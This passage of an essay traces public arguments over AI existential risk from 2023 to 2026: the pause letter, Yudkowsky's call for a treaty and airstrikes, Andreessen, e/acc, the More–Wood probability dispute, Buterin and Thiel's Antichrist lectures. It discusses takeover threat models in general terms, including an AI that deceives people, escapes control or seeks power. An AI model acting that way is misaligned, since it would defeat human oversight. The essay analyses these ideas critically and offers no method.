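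Ćirković's political accusations resemble the ones he resents. He calls Becker's proposals radical socialism, detects "totalitarian inquisitorial practices" in attacks on existential-risk research, and describes Becker's approach as "deeply regressive". Becker does want to eliminate billionaires by taxing away their fortunes, but high taxes are not inquisitorial. Ćirković also suggests that it is absurd to say people who try to prevent disasters can be dangerous themselves. It is not absurd, and Cremer and Kemp made that argument from inside the field.

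Ćirković also rejects the claim that AI will exterminate people, a warning most of his colleagues now consider urgent. He defends existential-risk studies as the foundation of all thinking about the future, but calls this claim "unsupported nonsense" and a dangerous case of crying wolf. He argues that new forms of life need not destroy older ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of more complex cells, and birds flourished alongside mammals. Following Hanson, he regards future AIs as humanity's descendants, whom people would be foolish to fight.

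The biology is sound but not very reassuring. Many species died out after humans arrived, usually because people wanted their land or meat rather than out of ill will. Whether people would survive like the bacteria or die out like the dodo depends on the machines' goals and power. Ćirković is closer to Becker than to Yudkowsky here, since he and Becker both regard the fear of superintelligence as a harmful distraction. Ćirković objects that it slows the future he hopes for, and Becker that it flatters the people building AI.

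## 2023: The pause letter, the techno-optimists and Max More's case against AI doom

ITIF gave its 2015 Luddite Award to people who mostly wanted money for safety research. In March 2023, some of the same people asked AI companies to pause training of their most powerful models, which gave critics a specific proposal to attack. The investor Marc Andreessen replied with two essays, one of which listed "existential risk" as an enemy. Max More resumed the argument he had begun with Bill Joy.

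### Six months without a bigger model

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories would not agree quickly. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signatories replied that this point was "now".

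*AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) reports that the letter also called on laboratories to use the pause to develop safety protocols for independent experts to audit, and on governments to regulate highly capable AI and make someone liable for the harm it caused. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) adds that the organisers were not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. They wanted to halt a few very large projects for six months, which is far from hostility to technology in general.

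By 29 March, the pause letter had more than 1,100 signatories (Fortune, 2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. A week later, the letter had over 14,000 signatories.

Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. "We need to shut it all down," he wrote in *Time* magazine, arguing that a laboratory might cross a fatal threshold without noticing and that solving the safety problem could take decades. He wanted a worldwide ban that governments would enforce, if necessary, by bombing rogue data centres. Critics often treated the two proposals together, though a person could support the pause and oppose the airstrikes.

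Extropians had argued about delay on mailing lists for more than twenty years with little practical effect, but by 2023 politicians were listening. CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* describes a bipartisan working group under Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader of the US Senate, and a hearing on 16 May at which members of both parties called for tougher rules. At that hearing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that the government license the most powerful models. Investors who disliked such ideas had to persuade the same politicians.

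No leading laboratory announced the pause that the letter's signatories had hoped for, so any effect the letter had came through later laws and public opinion.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In June 2023 a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay by its co-founder Andreessen. He explained the demand for regulation with an old comparison from economics. When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink ruined society, and bootleggers benefited because it removed their legal competitors. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of his argument, the "Baptists" of AI sincerely spread the panic and the "Bootleggers" take advantage of it.

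Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks had since grown much larger. He expected AI rules to protect big companies from competition in the same way, even if the people who first asked for the rules were right about the danger.

The argument fits Altman's proposal better than it fits the letter. Licensing can keep small companies out of a market, while an established company can afford the lawyers. A pause on training anything beyond GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI most, because it was ahead and others could have caught up. Rivals therefore had a selfish reason to sign, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But a selfish motive does not show a warning is false, and Andreessen admitted he also had to answer the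 warnings on their merits.

He also classed AI safety researchers as bootleggers, since their salaries and grants depend on alarm about AI. Andreessen also meets this test, because his firm makes money if governments leave AI alone. He ended the essay by saying that he and his firm were "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they could.

Andreessen called the fear that AI will decide to kill people a "category error". He argued that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Like Steven Pinker's similar argument, this overlooks the possibility that a machine without such a drive may still seek power as a means to its goal. The toaster comparison is also weak because Andreessen himself expected AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

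He also complained that believers in AI doom offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say how anyone would know that danger was near, though his own forecast that AI will save the world is no easier to test in advance. His demand for tests is reasonable, and it supports part of the letter, since independent reviewers would need them.

Enforcement was a more serious problem. Andreessen wrote that plutonium is rare but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, so stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. The letter required much less, because only a few companies had enough specialised chips to train a model larger than GPT-4. But Andreessen's objection becomes stronger the longer a ban lasts, because, as Cannon pointed out, hardware was getting cheaper and algorithms more efficient. A forbidden model would eventually need far fewer chips, and inspectors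 would have to watch far more people.

Andreessen accepted two dangers. The first was that criminals and terrorists would use AI. He wanted the police to enforce existing laws and defenders to use AI against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second, which he feared more, was that China would dominate the technology and spread its methods of controlling people. He concluded that the West should develop AI as fast as it could. But if an AI might escape its makers' control, winning the race would not remove that danger, and hurrying would leave less time to deal with it.

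### The "technopanic" explanation

In the same essay Andreessen praised Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old alarms about inventions such as electric light and the car. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt and colleagues have developed this argument into an analysis of what they call the AI "technopanic". They argue that journalists favour frightening forecasts, wealthy donors fund the groups that produce them, and politicians respond with hasty laws against dangers that nobody has demonstrated.

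This is a plausible explanation of how fear of AI spread so quickly in the spring of 2023. But a true warning can spread in the same way, and a collection of false alarms leaves out the warnings that proved correct. The inventors of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals meant well, and few people listened to the early objectors. And no archive could contain an alarm about human extinction that turned out to be correct.

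People can also think the public is panicking and still want precautions. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) called "continuous communication, coordination and cooperation" among countries, developers and professional bodies essential for heading off risks as they develop. That approach suits dangers that grow slowly enough for people to notice them, but Yudkowsky based his case for a ban on the possibility that the worst danger might grow too fast for them to notice.

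### "A form of murder"

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, went further that October. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that he had influence with Senator Schumer and was to be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI. It also described a separate group of critics, many of them academics, who dismissed both the hopes and the fears as "AI hype".

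Needless delay does kill people. *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century* gives the example of a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials. Six of those years were due to precautions the World Health Organization took after other regulators had approved it. The essay appeared on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky founded, so people Andreessen regarded as opponents were familiar with his best argument.

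Suppose, for illustration, that models more powerful than GPT-4 would prevent 1 percent of deaths and that the pause would delay this benefit by six months. About 170,000 people die each day, or 31 million in six months, so the delay would lead to about 310,000 deaths that the models would have prevented. That would be a terrible loss. But counting only people now alive, the pause would still save more lives than were lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 26,000. Andreessen could reply that the pause would not lower the risk at all, but he would have to argue for that, because calling delay murder does not show it.

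The manifesto then lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. He describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life, under names including "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "Precautionary Principle". He traces many of the ideas behind it to communism. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argues that he would have made a powerful case about the harm of slowing innovation if he had stopped before the list.

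"Existential risk" is an odd entry in Andreessen's list, because Bostrom's definition of the term counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe and Andreessen also writes, "Our enemy is stagnation." The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes Bertrand Russell, who warned in a 1955 manifesto with Albert Einstein that nuclear weapons might end the human race, and Kurzweil, who wanted researchers to give up particular dangerous designs.

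Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies, objected to being cast as an enemy of progress. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he called himself a techno-optimist too, by which he meant someone who works to recognise and reduce the risks so that people can enjoy the benefits.

### e/acc and the "decels"

The list of saints begins with two anonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Both belonged to leaders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the May 2022 tweet in which "Beff Jezos" introduced e/acc, and a common reply asking what it was. Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, identifies Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing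 and AI at Google's research division X and then founded a computing company, Extropic.

The founders gave their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they published two months after the tweet. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy from its surroundings and disperse it, so the universe favours futures in which more of this happens.
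2. Life is good at capturing energy, and intelligence makes it better.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
4. A central authority cannot control such a system well, because it has poor information, relies on simple models and may become corrupt.
5. Central control also reduces variety, and without variety a system cannot adapt.
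6. People should therefore let the process run freely and help it to go faster.

The fifth step relies on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher that relates the speed of natural selection to the amount of variation in a population. In an invented example, half the firms in an industry triple in size each year and the other half, equally large at the start, do not grow. The industry doubles in the first year. The fast growers then make up three-quarters of it, so in the second year it grows by a factor of 2.5. If every firm had doubled each year, the industry would have grown by a factor of 2 in both years.

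This is a good argument against regulators who force every company to do the same thing. But it depends on failures destroying only the firms that make them. An experiment that killed everyone would leave no survivors to select from, and the founders do not explain why the process would avoid such an experiment.

They also infer what people should do from what the universe favours, and describe e/acc as following the "will of the universe". A reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the ecosystem. The reply is fair, because even if physics made some future likely, people could still have good reasons to resist it.

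The founders of e/acc distance themselves from transhumanism, which they consider too attached to the human form. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of them, including Jezos, call themselves post-humanists. They might therefore count a future in which conscious machines replaced people as a success, as Hans Moravec did. Andreessen, by contrast, wrote in his manifesto that the machinery of technology and markets "works for us" and that people will always be its masters. A reader who joined e/acc after reading the manifesto might not have realised how little some of the movement's founders cared whether humanity survived.

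The movement calls its opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* describes the movement's view as a battle between good accelerationists and evil decels, in language that Andreessen echoed. "Decel" is more accurate than "Luddite" because it refers to a view about speed and does not imply a dislike of machines. But it applies equally to people who support a six-month pause and those who support a permanent worldwide ban, and the first group may reject such a ban.

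Some transhumanists joined the accelerationists anyway. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomed the movement as a strong dose of libertarianism, although its writer claimed to be more moderate in practice.

The accelerationists also have a link to neoreaction. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from the philosopher Nick Land, whom he lists among the saints, and the e/acc founders credit Land with accelerationism's founding text. Land later wrote *The Dark Enlightenment*, one of neoreaction's best-known works. Borrowing Land's ideas does not prove that Andreessen or the e/acc founders share his politics. Critics who hold LessWrong's old contacts with neoreactionaries against existential-risk researchers should apply the same standard to the accelerationists.

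### More on the pause and on "existential opportunity"

More answered the letter in the spring with *Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress*, which Cannon summarises and quotes. He called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and thought tougher measures, such as bombing data centres and jailing researchers, were worse. He argued that people had wrongly predicted global disasters for centuries, so anyone who predicts another should have strong evidence. He doubted that China or Russia would stop. He also argued that a pause would delay medical research and life extension, which had mattered to him since his first reply to Joy.

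He added that a pause might create a "hardware overhang". If chips kept improving while nobody trained larger models, developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. Eugen Leitl had feared the same build-up in 2001 but concluded that people should wait.

The size of the leap depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every six months, developers could scale up by one doubling at once after a six-month pause, and by twenty doublings, or about a million times, after a ten-year pause. The objection is therefore much weaker against the letter than against a long ban that doesn't restrict chip production.

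More favored some limits on AI development. He opposed connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI and wanted reasonable transparency, though he also wanted companies to keep some research confidential to stop bad actors from catching up. He thought people had exaggerated the threat from a single superintelligence, because there would probably be many AIs with conflicting goals. Competition might stop any one of them from taking over, but people could still suffer badly in a struggle among machines more powerful than themselves.

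In June he published a longer essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. Its title suggests that people should weigh what they might gain as seriously as what they might lose. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) had already called Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. This contrast is too sharp, because someone who expects an enormous gain from superintelligence has more reason to avoid dying before it arrives.

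More's essay drew on a list by the writer Rohit Krishnan of conditions that would all have to hold for an AI catastrophe. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, reproduces the eight. The AI would have to:

- have real intelligence
- be an agent, which pursues goals instead of just answering questions
- be able to act in the world
- be uncontrollable
- be unique, with no comparable rival
- have an alien morality
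- improve itself
- deceive people

If each of the eight conditions is uncertain, multiplying their probabilities can give a very small chance that all of them hold. Max More explained this method but was uneasy about it, so he listed his own obstacles to an AI disaster without multiplying any probabilities.

### Liability instead of a Department of AI

More particularly opposed a central "Department of AI". He repeated his old complaint that precautionary regulators presume an innovation guilty, and argued that they prevent people from learning by forbidding trial and error. He expected any central agency to behave this way because its officials would be blamed for accidents but not for inventions that never appear, and because companies might capture the agency and turn its rules against their competitors. More recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how officials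 and interest groups pursue their own advantage.

More's example was the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did not approve construction of any new reactors between 1978 and 2012. The commission was only partly responsible for this gap, because rising costs and slower growth in demand also discouraged electricity companies from ordering reactors. Still, the case supports More's fear that a central agency will be too cautious.

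Max More preferred to "hold creators and users of AI accountable" under existing law. Courts could award damages or order product recalls, and insurers could charge careless companies higher premiums. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and nobody has to approve each invention in advance. The pause letter's signatories also wanted liability for harm caused by AI.

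Liability works less well as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion could spend $2 billion to remove a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. This would reduce society's expected losses by $100 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected losses would fall by only $1 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend $2 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow this gap, but insurers can also go bankrupt, and nobody would be left to collect after human extinction.

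### David Wood's reply

David Wood, the futurist who hopes to cure ageing without superintelligence, shared More's hopes for technology but replied on his blog with three objections. One was that More's essay implied a choice between stopping AI out of fear and rushing ahead. Wood compared humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge.

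Wood also insisted that people who worry about AI catastrophe were not calling for an end to all advanced AI. This was true of him and many others, but Yudkowsky had called for almost exactly that in March.

Wood's second objection was to the arithmetic. He argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways. People might configure it badly, attackers might take it over, it might meet conditions its designers had not foreseen, or several AIs might interact in unexpected ways. Any one of these would be enough, so the probabilities add up instead of shrinking. He grouped the failures into four families.

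The table works through both models with invented numbers. The last two rows show what happens when the assumptions change.

| Invented model | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Eight independent conditions, 50% each | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| Four independent routes, 5% each | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| Eight conditions, each 90% likely if the earlier ones hold | 0.9⁸ | 43% |
| Four independent routes, each needing five conditions at 50% | 1 − (1 − 0.5⁵)⁴ | 11.9% |

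The 0.4 percent in the first row depends on treating the conditions as independent. They are probably not, since an AI with real intelligence and its own goals is also more likely to deceive people and escape control. The third row allows for this and gives a risk about a hundred times as high. Some conditions may also be unnecessary. For example, two rival AIs could destroy humanity between them, and a machine powerful enough to win openly would not need to deceive anyone.

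Wood's model has a similar weakness. If the same careless company would cause all four kinds of failure, the routes overlap, and the total could be as low as 5 percent. His routes also include disasters that people would survive. A good estimate would multiply the probabilities of the conditions within each route and then combine the routes, as in the last row, but nobody has reliable figures for this.

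Wood's third objection was that regulators need not treat every risk alike. He distinguished between "harm", which is local and which people can learn from, and "ruin", which is global. Regulators could permit trial and error where the worst outcome is harm and be much stricter where it is ruin. This applies Bostrom's 2002 argument about trial and error to regulation, and it answers More's complaint about learning.

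### What More conceded

More replied on 26 June in a comment under Wood's post. He rejected the charge of binary thinking and pointed out that his essay had ended with measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing. He wrote that if he wanted the benefits whatever the consequences, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. He added that his proactionary principle leaves room for caution. By the standard of Andreessen's manifesto, in which "any deceleration" leads to deaths, More was himself an advocate of deceleration.

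He wrote that Wood's second point, about the arithmetic, was the one that prompted him to reflect more, and that the additive approach "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks. He still thought that a list of necessary conditions was mostly the right way to assess the specific scenario in which an AI kills everyone. He suggested that he and Wood were discussing different sets of risks and might not disagree very much.

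That settles only part of the dispute, because there are also several ways AI could kill everyone. A list of conditions drawn from one scenario can show only that this scenario is unlikely.

More did not change his position on regulation. He answered that it was easy to say regulation need not be harmful, but that real agencies had repeatedly done harm. Wood would have to explain how an agency that began by regulating risks of ruin could avoid extending its rules to ordinary harm. One answer is a narrow legal limit, such as a rule that covers only the largest training runs, though officials might later ask to widen it.

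### Between the camps

Cannon, also a transhumanist, agreed with Yudkowsky that the risk was momentous but disagreed with the ban. He expected secretive developers to carry on despite it, and he wanted people to respond by decentralising power. He did not say how decentralising power would stop a dangerous AI.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a more detailed plan along these lines in November 2023. In *My techno-optimism*, he replied to Andreessen's manifesto by agreeing that technology had brought enormous benefits and that delaying it usually does serious harm. He made an exception for AI, because it might become a new kind of mind that surpasses people and could drive them extinct. He also feared that it would help governments and companies concentrate power.

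Buterin proposed "d/acc", which means speeding up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. His examples included vaccines and cleaner indoor air against pandemics, more secure software against hackers, and tools that help the public judge disputed claims. This is Bostrom's differential technological development with an added preference for defences that need no central authority. It therefore avoids much of the surveillance and coercion that extropians had objected to since 2000.

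Andreessen had also recommended defensive uses of AI, but he wanted to accelerate everything else too. Buterin's plan works only if people can tell in advance which technologies favour defenders. Better air filters clearly do, but an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Filters and secure software also would not necessarily stop a superintelligence. Buterin recognised this problem and hoped that people could eventually keep up with AI by linking their brains to computers, much as More had suggested in his reply to Joy. Those links would take time to develop, so the plan gives some support to slowing AI down.

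Bostrom also worried about both the dangers of AI and the possibility that it would be blocked. In an interview with UnHerd that November, he said it would be tragic if people never developed advanced AI, because he thought every path to a really great future led through it. He had told a journalist much the same in 2015. He welcomed the new attention to the dangers after decades of neglect and wanted people to be extremely careful about the transition to advanced AI. But he had begun to fear that public opinion might turn so strongly against AI that governments would block it permanently. He still thought this unlikely, but less so than a year earlier.

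## 2025 and 2026: Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures and the fight over AI bans

In 2023 Bostrom worried that governments might block advanced AI permanently. In 2025 the investor Peter Thiel counted him among the people helping to bring that about. Thiel tied the fear of extinction to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition rules the world shortly before it ends. Most of his argument does not depend on the theology. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed the kind of law Thiel feared.

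### "A Luddite who wants to stop all science"

Thiel co-founded PayPal and the surveillance and data-analysis company Palantir. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco, and journalists obtained recordings. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* quotes the first lecture, in which he said that the Antichrist of the seventeenth or eighteenth century would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove. He said the modern one is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the Swedish climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second lecture he called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

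The part about science is false. Thunberg told Congress in 2019 to listen to the scientists. Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, and since 2002 Bostrom has counted a permanent end to progress as an existential catastrophe. The part about world government deserves more attention, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both written in favour of strong international controls.

Thiel had once helped Yudkowsky's career. Gizmodo quotes a book about Sam Altman that dates Thiel's funding of the Singularity Institute to 2005. Thiel was then paying for work towards the technology that Yudkowsky now wants to ban. In 2006, Thiel, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil created the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which became a prominent meeting place for transhumanists, extropians and AI researchers.

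Thiel also has money at stake. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg 2026) calls him an early backer of dozens of AI companies and notes that Palantir depends on light oversight. Lichtenberg finds it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist resembles everyone who wants to regulate him. As with ITIF's donors and Andreessen's firm, this financial interest does not refute Thiel's argument.

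### From fear to a world state

Unlike Pinker, Thiel does not tell people that their fears are imaginary. He borrows his starting point from *One World or None*, a 1946 documentary that urged nations to unite because of the atomic bomb. The Christian magazine Seen & Unseen explains that he considers such a global government the most insidious danger of all. In a remark that the magazine Arc quotes, he said that the choice between one world and none is the same as the question "antichrist or Armageddon". Without the theology, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

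1. Modern technology could cause a global catastrophe, and people are afraid of it.
2. Frightened people will accept a global authority that promises "peace and safety".
3. To keep its promise, the authority has to control research everywhere, so progress stops.
4. No free country remains to resist it or offer refuge, so it can become a tyranny and last indefinitely.
5. This outcome is worse than the catastrophe, or more likely.

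Lichtenberg describes the "legionnaires" as unwitting helpers who build institutions that somebody else will take over, and they need not want a tyranny. The argument is therefore mainly about the effects of caution, although Thiel also accuses the three of intending to stop science.

*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AI matters so much to Thiel because he thinks it is the only promising technology for avoiding stagnation. If he is wrong, a world that banned superintelligence could still make progress in medicine, energy and space travel. Wood's plan to repair the damage of ageing with biotechnology and existing AI relies on Thiel being wrong about this.

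Some historical evidence supports the second and fourth steps. Reason compares Thiel's warning to *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), in which the historian Robert Higgs argued that American government grew during emergencies and kept much of its new power afterwards. Thiel's own examples are tax treaties, sanctions and the financial surveillance that expanded after the Patriot Act of 2001. He complained that "it's become quite difficult to hide one's money". These examples show that emergency powers can outlast the emergency and spread across borders. But they don't support the third step, since technology advanced quickly while governments were building that system. And the treaty against ozone-destroying chemicals binds nearly every country but hasn't produced a world government.

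The fifth step depends on probabilities, which Thiel did not give. Let *c* be the chance of catastrophe without global controls, *r* the chance that remains with them, and *t* the chance that the controls turn into a permanent tyranny if the catastrophe does not happen. If the tyranny is as bad as extinction, controls are worthwhile when *r* + (1 − *r*) × *t* is less than *c*. The figures in the table are invented.

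| Case | Catastrophe without controls | Catastrophe with controls | Chance of tyranny | Total risk with controls | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave danger, tyranny unlikely | 20% | 5% | 5% | 9.8% | Controls |
| Grave danger, tyranny likelier | 20% | 5% | 25% | 28.8% | No controls |
| Small danger | 3% | 1% | 5% | 6% | No controls |
| Narrow treaty on one technology | 20% | 10% | 1% | 10.9% | Controls |

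The second row is the situation Thiel has in mind. Even there, controls would be better for someone who thinks permanent tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, since the total would fall to about 17 percent. His argument leaves out the limited treaty in the last row, which may remove less of the danger than a world state would but also carries much less risk of tyranny.

Thiel declined to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist. He warns against using the threat of AI to justify emergency measures, but he was less wary of such measures when he approved of the cause. Reason quotes him praising an anti-communism in which "you could do some pretty bad stuff because the communists were so much worse".

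### Bostrom's "vulnerable world"

Thiel's best evidence is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. RSN's *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession* reports that Thiel used it to illustrate how the Antichrist might appear. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

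His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need rare materials, but nobody knew in advance that they would. If anyone could make an atomic bomb at home from common materials, and one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be about 8,100 such people today. Police who stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss about eight, and ordinary law enforcement tolerates a much higher failure rate.

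Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little power to stop crimes before they happen, there is no reliable way to solve global problems that need cooperation, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

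Bostrom then describes what preventive policing might require at the extreme. In his "high-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how a government could misuse the system. For dangers from states, he considers a global authority strong enough to overrule them.

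Thiel is therefore right that Bostrom gave reasons for global government and mass surveillance. But Bostrom left open whether the hypothesis is true, and made the strength of the case for such measures depend on how probable it is. He also listed the dangers, including despots whom nobody could overthrow, an intolerant majority imposing its views on everyone, and a world order with a single point of failure. He warned that even building a surveillance system and leaving it switched off would create a risk that somebody switches it on.

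He did not propose stopping science either. He thought a general halt to technological development was hardly possible and would mean giving up far too much. He intended the policing to let people keep developing new technologies. This contradicts Thiel's third step, in which a global authority keeps people safe by ending progress.

The conditional wording does not answer every objection, because Bostrom also wrote that nobody should be at all confident that the hypothesis is false. A reader who agrees has some reason to start building the surveillance now. Émile Torres, who agrees with Thiel on little else, attacked the paper on these grounds in 2021 as an example of where longtermist thinking can lead.

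The economist Bryan Caplan had already made a secular version of Thiel's argument in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom and Ćirković edited. Caplan argued that a totalitarian world government would be unusually stable because its subjects could not see people living better in freer countries. He guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of one arising within a thousand years and lasting for at least another thousand. The figure is little more than a hunch, but readers can compare it with the risk of extinction. Existential-risk researchers were therefore publishing this warning 17 years before Thiel accused them of ignoring it.

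### Yudkowsky's treaty and the use of force

Yudkowsky's proposal is less conditional. In his 2023 essay for *Time*, he asked governments to track every advanced chip, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. He wanted no exception for armies. He might have allowed one for systems trained only on problems in biology, but would drop it if it complicated matters. In a later essay in *The Atlantic*, which Gizmodo quotes, he called on countries to "put a simple stop to the race for superintelligence by international treaty".

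The airstrikes he proposed could also hit countries that did not sign the treaty, and he wanted signatories to accept some risk of nuclear war. He opposes violence by individuals, but he has distinguished it from such strikes because a state can announce its conditions in advance, so anyone who wants to avoid a strike can do so.

Members of such a treaty would keep their own laws, armies and elections, so it would not be a world government. But it would override the sovereignty of countries that refused to join, which gives Thiel's charge some basis. It would also restrict research. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for governments to forbid the publication of more efficient methods for building AI. The claim that they want to "stop all science" is false, but they do want to stop some research.

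Whether force could be justified depends on how dangerous the forbidden project is. Suppose a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, which amounts to 20 million expected deaths. If the project has a 10 percent chance of killing all 8.1 billion people alive, the strike would prevent 810 million expected deaths. If that chance is below about 0.25 percent, the strike would do more harm than good. The calculation assumes that one strike would end the danger rather than just delay it, and that the attackers have identified the right building. Pinker's example of the weapons Saddam Hussein did not have is a good reason to doubt the last assumption.

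### The 2026 essay and the pope

Thiel took his lectures to Paris in January 2026 and to Rome in March. On 13 July the conservative religious journal *First Things* published his essay "The Pope and the Antichrist", according to the National Catholic Reporter. He wrote it with Sam Wolfe, his co-author on an earlier essay on the subject for the same journal. Lichtenberg describes the new essay's Antichrist as a kindly administrator who cites existential risk, including from AI, to justify sweeping authority.

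The essay seems to be mostly about theology. The long extracts in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026) mention neither AI nor existential risk. In them, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living at the end of time and left hints about whom he suspected of being the Antichrist. In a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, the Antichrist holds an honorary doctorate in theology from the University of Tübingen and promises world peace. Thiel and Wolfe connect this figure with Hans Küng, a liberal Catholic theologian at Tübingen who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic.

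This takes the second step of Thiel's argument further than the lectures did. Küng had no power to enforce a common ethic and sought agreement through dialogue, yet the essay treats his search for peace as a sign of the Antichrist. If even voluntary agreement is suspicious, no safety measure that involves several countries can be acceptable. Thiel's argument is more convincing when it is about coercive power, because a common ethic cannot force anyone to comply.

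Pope Leo XIV had devoted his first encyclical to AI that May. Walters (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel in Aspen* that Thiel then accused him of inadvertently serving as a "Chinese communist agent" by calling for regulation. This seems to conflict with Thiel's objection about a world state, since rules that China ignores are not global. Together, the two objections form a dilemma in which rules for the West alone help China and rules for everyone lead to tyranny. An arms-control treaty between rivals would avoid both outcomes, because each side keeps its own government and checks that the other complies.

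In lectures in Nashville that September and October, Thiel said that Pope Leo and Barack Obama were using AI's unpopularity to make themselves more popular, and that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI". *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) contrasts him with the heads of the leading AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called on the industry to slow down deliberately so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had publicly backed him. If supporting a slowdown makes someone a Luddite, the label also covers the people building the most advanced AI, so it is not much use for identifying opponents of technology.

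### Replies from believers and unbelievers

Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's for almost 25 years, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. He asks readers to "consider the source", a man who made the first investment in Facebook. That record is a reason to listen to Thiel about start-ups, but it is weaker evidence about the end of the world, where he has had no chance to test his judgement.

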